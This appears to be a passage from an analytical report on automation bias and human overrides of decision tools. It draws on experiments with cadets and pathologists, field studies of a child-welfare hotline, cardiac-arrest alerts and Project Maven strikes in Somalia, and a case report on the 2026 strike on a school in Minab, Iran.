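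Few people at the top of the scale had tested knowledge of AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, explain that factual knowledge counted for a fifth of the score because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the knowledge questions correctly. The rest reflected experience with AI applications, programming experience and exposure to the topic. The curve is therefore better evidence about people who have used or read about AI than about experts. Most aid workers have tried a chatbot a few times and would probably fall in the lower half of the scale, where the risk of overreliance is greatest.

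### West Point cadets compared with civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains many of the US Army's officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants first learned to identify aircraft from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the last five rounds, which were harder, the researchers could hide one of the three features completely. After each answer, participants received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer.

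Eight of the nine conditions differed in whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and whether the advice was correct. In the ninth, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and they got neither advice nor a chance to revise.

Kahn and colleagues report several rates that are easy to confuse.

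| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after any advice (comparison of conditions) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed their answer after any advice (summary statistics) | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

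The first two rows appear to measure the same thing, but one set of figures is about twice the other, and the paper does not explain why. In both, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as civilians. These rows include changes for the better, so they don't measure overreliance. In the last two rows, which do, the cadets' rate was less than half the civilians'. The last row is easier to interpret because it excludes rounds in which the AI was right.

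Cadets also responded more than civilians to what they were told about the adviser's testing. By the first measure in the table, cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they were told testing was still under way. The figures for civilians were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made little difference to either group.

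Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But they assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing rather than to evidence of accuracy. Trusting such a claim is sensible when it is true and the tests took place in similar conditions, but less so when each side of a contract assumes that the other has checked the tool, as Coppi found in aid procurement. An officer who trusts such claims could rely too much on a target-recommendation system that passed its tests in a different country or an earlier war.

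The figures for algorithm aversion need more caution. According to the paper, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of easy rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. The civilian figure represents 718 rejections in 1,592 rounds. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice. The researchers therefore seem to have counted all such rounds, including those in which the advice matched the participant's first answer.

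If half of the advice was correct, as random assignment implies, civilians received correct advice about 796 times, and 718 rejections would be 90 per cent of that. Many of these people had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The similar figures for the two groups could then hide a real difference. If the cadets were more often right the first time, as they were in practice, fewer of their supposed rejections came from people who needed the advice.

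### Possible reasons for the cadets' lower error rate

In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing between friend and enemy. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's, so some of what the researchers counted as automation bias among civilians may have been a reasonable strategy.

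Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI, and the cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice. This suggests that skill doesn't explain the whole gap, although five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

The researchers suggest that education about AI may have protected the cadets. If it had, participants with more background in AI should have followed wrong advice less often, but the analysis showed no such effect. However, the analysis tested for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed the curve that Horowitz and Kahn described. The researchers say that they cannot prove that training made the difference.

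The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. The cadets attended an American academy and 72 per cent were men, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and 43 per cent were men. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets the course director contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than those who didn't.

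General trust in AI can't explain much of the gap, since the cadets scored 0.61 and the civilians 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. They differed more on whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Among civilians, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed led by seven points.

The cadets were also students, not serving officers. They were about 22 years old on average, and the survey took them a median of 12 minutes. The experiment is good evidence that these cadets resisted wrong advice better than these civilians did, but it does not show how a tired officer would respond after many recommendations in one shift.

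### Time pressure

Everyone in the aircraft experiments had a time limit, so the results cannot show what participants would have done with more time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a time limit in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology specialists, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from an AI model. Both times, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images.

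The researchers used the errors of a working model instead of inventing them. The model was trained on one set of breast cancer images, and the study also included images from two other datasets. About half of the model's results were highly accurate. The rest contained substantial errors, partly because the datasets differed, so participants faced a small, real example of distribution shift.

The table shows how far the specialists' estimates were from the true value on average, in percentage points.

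| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The AI improved the average estimate and seemed to reduce the effect of the time limit. The researchers then looked at a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, which matters for treatment because one type of DNA test needs samples with at least that share. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the specialist's estimate moved across the threshold to the AI's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced a new one in 38.

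The average error fell, but changes that crossed the threshold did slightly more harm than good. The difference between 29 and 38 is too small to prove that the AI made these decisions worse. Still, the result shows why an agency that uses a cut-off to decide who gets aid should count wrong decisions as well as average error. A household may lose its food aid if its estimated income moves from two dollars below the poverty line to one dollar above it, whereas a move from 40 to 30 dollars above the line has no effect.

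Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 new mistakes as automation bias, a rate of about 7 per cent. Earlier medical studies they cite found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. But specialists' estimates of this kind vary from one day to the next, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the specialists might have crossed the threshold without AI advice.

These mistakes were equally common with and without the time limit, 19 in each condition, but the limit seemed to make them worse. The mistaken estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the limit and 28 points with it, though 19 cases per condition are few for such a comparison. The specialists also relied more on the AI when they had only ten seconds, going from 0.48 to 0.54 on a measure similar to the weight of advice.

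Earlier results were mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rice and colleagues (2008) in which time pressure increased dependence on automation, and one by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which people relied on it less when time was critical. One possible explanation is that a deadline leaves people less time to check the advice, but can also leave them less time to read it at all. Which effect matters more would depend on whether the tool gives a quick answer or one that takes effort to interpret. Relief workers told Pantiris and colleagues that staff fall back on routine in an emergency, and they were describing tools of the second kind.

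### Workload

A countdown is also a poor imitation of time pressure at work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel pressed for time mainly because they have many cases, not because each case has a time limit. The flight simulator came closer to a real workload, because the students had to keep steering while they watched the map and gauges.

The aid in Skitka's experiment did not free students to concentrate on harder questions, a benefit managers often hope for. Students with the aid found the flights just as difficult as the others did, reported the same effort, and steered no better. They stopped watching the gauges closely but gained no measurable attention for anything else. An office that introduces a forecast to give planners more time to phone the districts should check whether they make more calls.

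### Experience and confidence

In Rosbach and colleagues' study, more experienced specialists relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, so someone with more than 15 years in the field would score about 0.18 lower than someone with less than five. Only two participants were in the least experienced group, so the estimate for beginners is weak. The researchers cite an earlier study by Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), which similarly found that less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when software disagreed with them.

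Yet experience did not stop the pilots from shutting down a healthy engine. This may be because the pathologists had already formed their own estimate from the image, whereas the pilots first learned of the supposed fire from the alarm and would have had to search for evidence against it. An experienced aid worker may likewise resist a wrong poverty score for a village she visited last week but accept a wrong alert about a place nobody has reached.

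Specialists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were more confident after seeing its prediction had relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale with the AI, perhaps because agreement with it felt like confirmation. A coordinator could therefore be wrong to take a planner's confidence as a sign that she has checked a forecast.

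Less reliance is not always better, however. Rosbach and colleagues describe the specialists as *anchored* on the AI, meaning that its prediction pulled their judgement towards it. The specialists gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. These weights alone do not show overreliance, because the combination rule in the theory section implies that equal weights are ideal when two estimates are independent and equally accurate. A stronger sign of overreliance is that the specialists also moved towards the AI when its predictions were poor, although less strongly.

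### Why people catch fewer errors from a better tool

Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Parasuraman and Manzey's work suggests that inattention is part of the reason, but the same thing can happen to an attentive reviewer who makes the best use of what she knows. Suppose she checks 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of which are correct. Her own judgement is right 85 per cent of the time, and her errors are independent of the tool's. She and the tool will disagree in 29 cases, and she will be right in 17 of them, so she should trust herself whenever they disagree. She then catches 17 of the tool's 20 errors but also rejects 12 correct recommendations, which leaves 15 wrong final decisions.

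If an upgrade makes the tool right in 95 cases, it will be right more than three times as often as she is when they disagree. Unless she can tell which disagreements it gets wrong, she should always follow it. If she does, she will catch none of its errors, but only five decisions will be wrong instead of 15.

| | Tool 80% accurate | Tool 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the tool makes | 20 | 5 |
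| Errors she catches | 17 | 0 |
| Wrong final decisions | 15 | 5 |

A low catch rate may therefore mean that a tool is good, and an agency should not judge its reviewers by this figure alone. Following the tool becomes dangerous when conditions change. If a flood reduces the tool's accuracy to 60 per cent and the reviewer keeps following it out of habit, 40 out of every 100 decisions will be wrong. If her own judgement is still as good as before, she would have made only 15 mistakes without the tool.

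BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar pattern in a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, cutting their mistakes by more than two-thirds. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Without the AI, the clinicians would have avoided those mistakes but made a larger number of others.

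This defence of the reviewer does not apply to Skitka's students. They knew that the gauges were always right, so the aid's past accuracy could not justify following it when its advice contradicted the gauge readings.

### What low-stakes tasks leave out

Participants' mistakes in these experiments could not hurt anyone. If a student failed to notice a gauge, it returned to a safe value after ten seconds. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course grade for completing the survey, whatever their answers. Horowitz and Kahn note that, in research on algorithm aversion, people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. Laboratory tasks may therefore exaggerate how readily people would accept a wrong target or evacuation order.

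The experiments may also understate how much of a problem reliance is in practice. Participants could reject the advice without having to explain this to a superior, delay a convoy or take the blame if the tool turned out to be right. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing orders could require military staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer might then follow wrong advice without being biased herself, and a test of individuals would not detect the problem.

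The pattern of errors was artificial too. The aid in the flight simulator failed on 12 of 100 events, and the advice about aircraft was wrong about half the time. The failures had no common cause that participants could discover. In a crisis, a tool may work well for months and then fail for every village served by the same broken phone mast. Staff might notice such a cluster more easily than scattered mistakes, or they might have stopped checking by then. Experiments lasting less than two hours cannot show which is more likely.

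The researchers gave participants a way to find out that the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias because participants could not always see enough of the aircraft to verify the recommendation. A planner with a forecast for a district that nobody can reach has the same problem.

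## Field studies: when staff follow or override tools in use

The strength of a field study's evidence depends on what researchers can compare staff decisions with. At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, a software fault showed staff wrong risk scores, and researchers could later calculate the correct ones. In Copenhagen, researchers showed emergency dispatchers a tool's alerts for a random half of the calls that triggered one. In Somalia, a monitoring group could only compare US strikes in the years before and after an AI system arrived, which is much weaker evidence.

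### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to screen each report in, which means sending a social worker to investigate, or to screen it out. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses government records to estimate the risk to each child. One model predicts whether the child will be removed from home, and another predicts whether somebody will report the child again. The worker sees one score from 1 to 20, the highest that either model gives any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

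The county later found that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the true values, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with those the workers saw. They analysed 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

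| Type of case | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Correct score at or above the "mandatory" threshold, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score at or above the threshold, after the tool | 71% |
| "Mandatory" label shown, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label shown wrongly | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, all other cases | about 30% |

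The workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. They screened in about 45 per cent of all reports both before and after its introduction, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for, but they chose more high-risk cases afterwards. If they had simply followed the tool, they would have treated the last two groups in the table alike, because the displayed scores were in the same range.

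The results of the visits support the workers' judgement. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

The recalculated score is only what the model would have produced with the right inputs, and the model can be wrong too. The visits come closer to ground truth, but only for the families who received one, so the study cannot show how many children the workers wrongly screened out. It also cannot show how many of the wrongly labelled cases the workers should have rejected, because a case with a correct score of 17, just below the threshold, may well deserve a visit.

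De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise from 58 to 71 per cent to the tool. But among cases that should have carried the "mandatory" label, workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If high scores had caused the rise, workers should have screened in closer to 58 per cent of the cases that wrongly showed low scores. The tool's arrival may have prompted workers to read all the records more closely, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

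### The workers' information and experience

Besides the score, the call workers had the caller's description of the situation and direct access to the county's records. Only the call was strictly independent of the tool, which used the same records. But the fault was in the queries, and the records still contained the right values. A relief planner whose tool has no reports from a flooded district can't correct it this way, because there is no intact copy of the reports to open.

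The tool displayed neither an explanation nor the values behind the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that if it had displayed these values, workers might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

The workers had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would correct its errors as well as these workers did, but their data end 17 months after its introduction, too soon to answer that. Bainbridge's account of fading skills gives a reason to expect a decline. An agency could check for one by having staff assess past cases without the tool every year, and by comparing people who learned the job before and after it arrived. The cases would have to be equally difficult each year, because worse results on a harder set could be mistaken for a loss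 of skill.

Workers corrected underestimates of risk more reliably than overestimates, which they clearly resisted only when scores were in the highest range. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland that found almost the reverse. When human errors produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount those that were too high but were more likely to follow those that were too low for violent offences. Perhaps people look hardest for the errors they fear most. Call workers may worry most about leaving a child in danger, while judges may worry most about imposing an excessive sentence. Aid staff who fear fraud might then notice ineligible families on their list more readily than eligible families missing from it.

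The tool had little effect on differences between groups. After it was introduced, workers screened in slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children. For cases above the "mandatory" threshold, the screen-in rate was unrelated to poverty in the family's neighbourhood. These comparisons concern how workers used the scores, which could still have been biased themselves. The tool relies partly on records of contact with public services, so it may have more data on families who have sought help than on those who haven't.

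### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatchers can tell a caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), but they must first recognise from the conversation that the patient's heart has stopped. In earlier tests on recorded calls, a machine-learning model recognised more cardiac arrests than Copenhagen's dispatchers had. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether the model would help the dispatchers recognise more.

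From September 2018 to December 2019, the model analyzed live calls and updated its estimate every second. When it detected a possible cardiac arrest, the system randomly either displayed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or suppressed it. The researchers then used Denmark's national registry to identify the patients who had actually had a cardiac arrest. The main comparison covers 654 confirmed cases.

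| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

All the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On average, the model raised its alert 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. If dispatchers had followed every alert they saw, they would have caught the 22 cases they missed.

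About 82 per cent of the alerts were false, so the dispatchers' apparent algorithm aversion may have been reasonable distrust. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool did not explain its predictions. Dispatchers could therefore test an alert only by asking the caller more questions, whereas call workers in Allegheny County could look up the family's records.

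Following every alert in both groups would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7 per cent, which a city might consider worthwhile in an ordinary year. After an earthquake, when every ambulance is in use, those 28 journeys could leave other patients waiting, so whether staff should follow an alert depends on what the ambulance would otherwise be doing.

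The trial also had little room to show a benefit. The researchers planned it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5 per cent of cases without alerts, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. Recognition was this high because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, many of which were probably obvious to people too. Across all cardiac arrests during the period, dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent and the model 85 per cent.

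A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the published counts runs from about two points worse with the alerts to seven points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. The trial can't show whether the alerts led to omission errors, because it left out arrests the model failed to detect.

### Overrides in retail and relief supply

Pricing errors give retailers a practical reason to let people override software. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall an automated system that priced a textbook at $23 million, and another error that put thousands of products on sale for a penny and cost small vendors up to £100,000. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms set the prices of most products at the online fashion retailer Zalando, while managers monitor them and can step in.

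For mistakes less obvious than these, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), set at a car-parts retailer, gives the usual argument for overrides, that managers may have private information the tool lacks. A merchant may know, for example, that a local garage is about to close. But a merchant who changes the order on a hunch, without such information, adds an error of her own.

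To see how these effects combine, suppose a forecast of food needs is typically off by 100 tonnes in 90 districts and by 300 tonnes in another ten, where displaced families have arrived but aren't in the data yet. A relief planner's hunches change the forecast at random, typically by 75 tonnes, and are unrelated to its errors. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared error over all 100 districts.

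| The planner's overrides | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 134 tonnes |
| Corrects the ten districts, reducing their error to 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Corrects the ten districts and follows hunches in the other 90 | 123 tonnes |
| Follows hunches in the 90 districts and leaves the ten alone | 152 tonnes |

In the third row, the planner still improves on the forecast, but her hunches cancel about two-thirds of the benefit from her knowledge. An agency that looked only at the overall result would conclude that her overrides help and might encourage her to override more often. If it asked her to record a reason for each override, it could compare the results of overrides based on facts with those based on hunches.

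Relief agencies should be careful about copying a retailer's rules for overrides. A retailer can judge its merchants by profit, but an aid agency has no profit to show whether it sent the right amount. A retailer that orders too many brake pads can also often sell them later, and one that orders too few loses some sales, but if a cut-off village receives too little food, people may go hungry before the next truck arrives. A planner may therefore be right to send more than the best forecast of need, even though this increases the average error, unless another district needs the food more.

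### US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses software to detect people, vehicles and other possible targets in images and video from drones and other sensors. The US military introduced it at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and published jointly with The Intercept, analyses civilian harm before and after that date. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's article, gives these figures, except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

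| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The most obvious alternative explanation is that there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine of 64 (14%) to 31 of 153 (20%), a difference that could be due to chance.

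Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, because one of its aims was to find more targets faster. But decisions in Washington also affect how often the US attacks. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes during Barack Obama's eight years as president, 219 in Donald Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. Strikes fell under Biden even though Maven had already been introduced, so the software alone did not keep the number high.

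The rules for strikes had also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty. Under that requirement, according to Bot Mutiny, the military had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and relied more on private contractors.

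The looser rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period combines about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. Comparing those nine months with the period after Maven's arrival would better separate the effects of the two changes, although it would cover few strikes.

The results also depend on whose casualty count is used. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions since 2007 killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. The two minimum figures in the table total 104 for four years, more than Airwars' lower estimate for the entire campaign. The November analysis therefore seems to include deaths that the other estimate leaves out, perhaps because it accepts weaker reports. Local journalists may also have investigated strikes more closely as the campaign grew, which would raise the count even if the strikes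 had not become deadlier.

Extending the comparison to the present would be difficult because U.S. Africa Command, which oversees US operations in the region, stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The command is still the source for the number of strikes in DeCamp (2026), *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a narrower claim than that it increased harm. The figures support this conclusion but don't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths, since looser rules might have led to even more deaths per strike without it. Testing this would require a list of the strikes that used AI, which the Pentagon rarely discloses.

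The Intercept's article contains no reply from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, told the reporters that the technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. In an earlier quarterly report, not written in response to this analysis, U.S. Africa Command said it was committed to minimising harm to civilians and would take all feasible precautions.

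These figures don't show whether officers relied too much on Maven, because they don't include what the software recommended or how officers checked it. Shabibi describes a 2019 raid in Barisha, Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, a farm labourer called Barakat, lost his right arm. He said the three men had been on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

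The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is accurate, the fatal mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat, and it is unclear from the published account whether the software or a person made that judgement. A military that measures only how well its software detects vehicles would count this case as a success.

Detection was often poor too. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first Maven models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. These figures are evidence of distribution shift, but they may not apply in Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on drone footage from Somalia.

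The military has occasionally linked Maven to particular strikes. Airwars reports that after a series of strikes in Iraq, US Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify the targets. The Defense Department later admitted one civilian casualty. If the military routinely made such disclosures, researchers could compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules and in the same months. They would still need to know what the officers saw before approving each strike.

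### What an override rate can show

An override rate is easy to calculate from a log, so a manager might use it to judge whether staff are checking a tool properly. But it combines two numbers that have opposite meanings:

override rate = (wrong recommendations rejected + correct recommendations rejected) / all recommendations

Suppose two aid offices each receive 1,000 recommendations. The first has a good tool and careful reviewers. The second has a poor tool and reviewers who reject 5 per cent of its recommendations almost at random.

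| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 | 15 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 10 | 35 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 320 |

The logs look the same, although the second office makes 16 times as many wrong decisions. A higher target for overrides would not help the second office unless its reviewers also got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

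A high override rate is equally ambiguous, since it can reflect carelessness, stubbornness or good judgement. Allegheny County's call workers overrode about a third of the "mandatory" labels, and the recalculated scores showed that they overrode more of the wrong labels than of the right ones. In Copenhagen, the registry showed that most alerts were false, so a high override rate there could have reflected good judgement.

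An office without such records can check a sample of its decisions, including recommendations that staff accepted. If the two offices each visited 50 randomly chosen households whose recommendations staff had accepted, the first would expect to find no more than one wrong decision and the second about 15. Checking only the overrides would miss most of the second office's errors, because its reviewers had approved 285 of the 300 wrong recommendations.

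## Case reports: decisions made on outdated or missing records

Checking a random sample of decisions shows how many went wrong, but explaining a particular error requires finding out what was wrong with the data, what the tool did with them, what the reviewers could see, and who found the mistake.

Journalists, human rights groups and United Nations investigators have publicly answered many of these questions about the US missile strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran. But the Pentagon has not released its own report, and most public information about the software comes from anonymous officials.

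### The strike and the number of dead

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces.

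Sources disagree on how many people died. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in March that Iranian authorities had reported at least 175 dead. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. But Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of a CNN investigation, says the same media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, so somebody may have mistaken a total for the number of children. The UN's fact-finding mission put the toll at more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, 156 people in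 all.

Most of these counts come from Iranian officials, so they are not independent. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist, Banafsheh Zand, who objected in March that only the regime had supplied figures and asked what boys were doing in a girls' school. ABC Color later reported that the school taught both boys and girls, which explains the boys' presence, and counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead. Human Rights Watch also matched some names on lists of victims with details on body bags and caskets. The US government had not confirmed any figure at the time of the Fox News report.

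### A military label on a school

US records listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which it had once been. The table combines satellite evidence from the Los Angeles Times and Antena 3 with the Los Angeles Times' account of the Pentagon inquiry in *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building stands inside the military compound | Satellite images |
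| 2016–2017 | A barrier and separate entrances divide it from the base | Satellite images |
| 2018 | The site has brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An intelligence analyst records changes at the site | Unnamed people familiar with the inquiry |
| Following years | Staff review the building several more times, but nobody updates the target database | Unnamed people familiar with the inquiry |
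| December 2025 | Dozens of people appear to be playing in the yard | Satellite images |

The analyst wrote the 2019 remark in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops targets, so the remark never reached commanders and the database record stayed outdated. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

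Old imagery alone does not explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old images. These would date from about 2019, when the dividing walls, separate entrance and pitch were already there. The label was probably older than the images, since CNN's sources said the information on the adjoining Revolutionary Guard site was more than ten years old. Someone who opens a picture labelled "naval facility" may mistake a marked-out yard for a parade ground, especially without an earlier picture for comparison.

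The repeated reviews may also have given false reassurance. If every reviewer started from the same label and looked only for signs of a naval base, the later reviews added little to the first. Published accounts don't explain what the later reviewers of the Minab building looked at, or whether any noticed the school and failed to record it.

### How the site reached the target list

Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the Minab compound was probably on a list of potential targets built up over decades by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Human Rights Watch, citing the New York Times, reports that Central Command officers then created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

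Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that staff then entered the school site, under its old label, into Palantir's Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. They said Maven, which combines more than 150 kinds of data, recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

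Maven also contains Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Military Times reports that Claude helps rank targets by strategic importance, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has published what Maven or Claude produced for the Minab site. The software may have moved the site up the list, or it may have passed along an entry that planners would have chosen anyway, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was already a high priority for Central Command.

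According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission found that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. If so, planners had a second reason to strike besides the old label. The published accounts from the Pentagon inquiry do not mention such a commander.

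Officials close to the inquiry allege that AI had a role in choosing this target, but no published official finding has confirmed it. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

### Two accounts of what the reviewers saw

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Under Palantir's contracts, the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. If staff took the absence of a warning to mean the record was sound, they made an omission error, which would be the best evidence of overreliance in the case.

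CNN's three sources described nearly the opposite problem. According to Antena 3's summary of their account, the targeting system did display warnings that the information was years old and needed rechecking. A senior officer had to approve each such target before it could go on the list. Senior commanders disregarded the warnings, and two of the sources said the commanders did so for speed.

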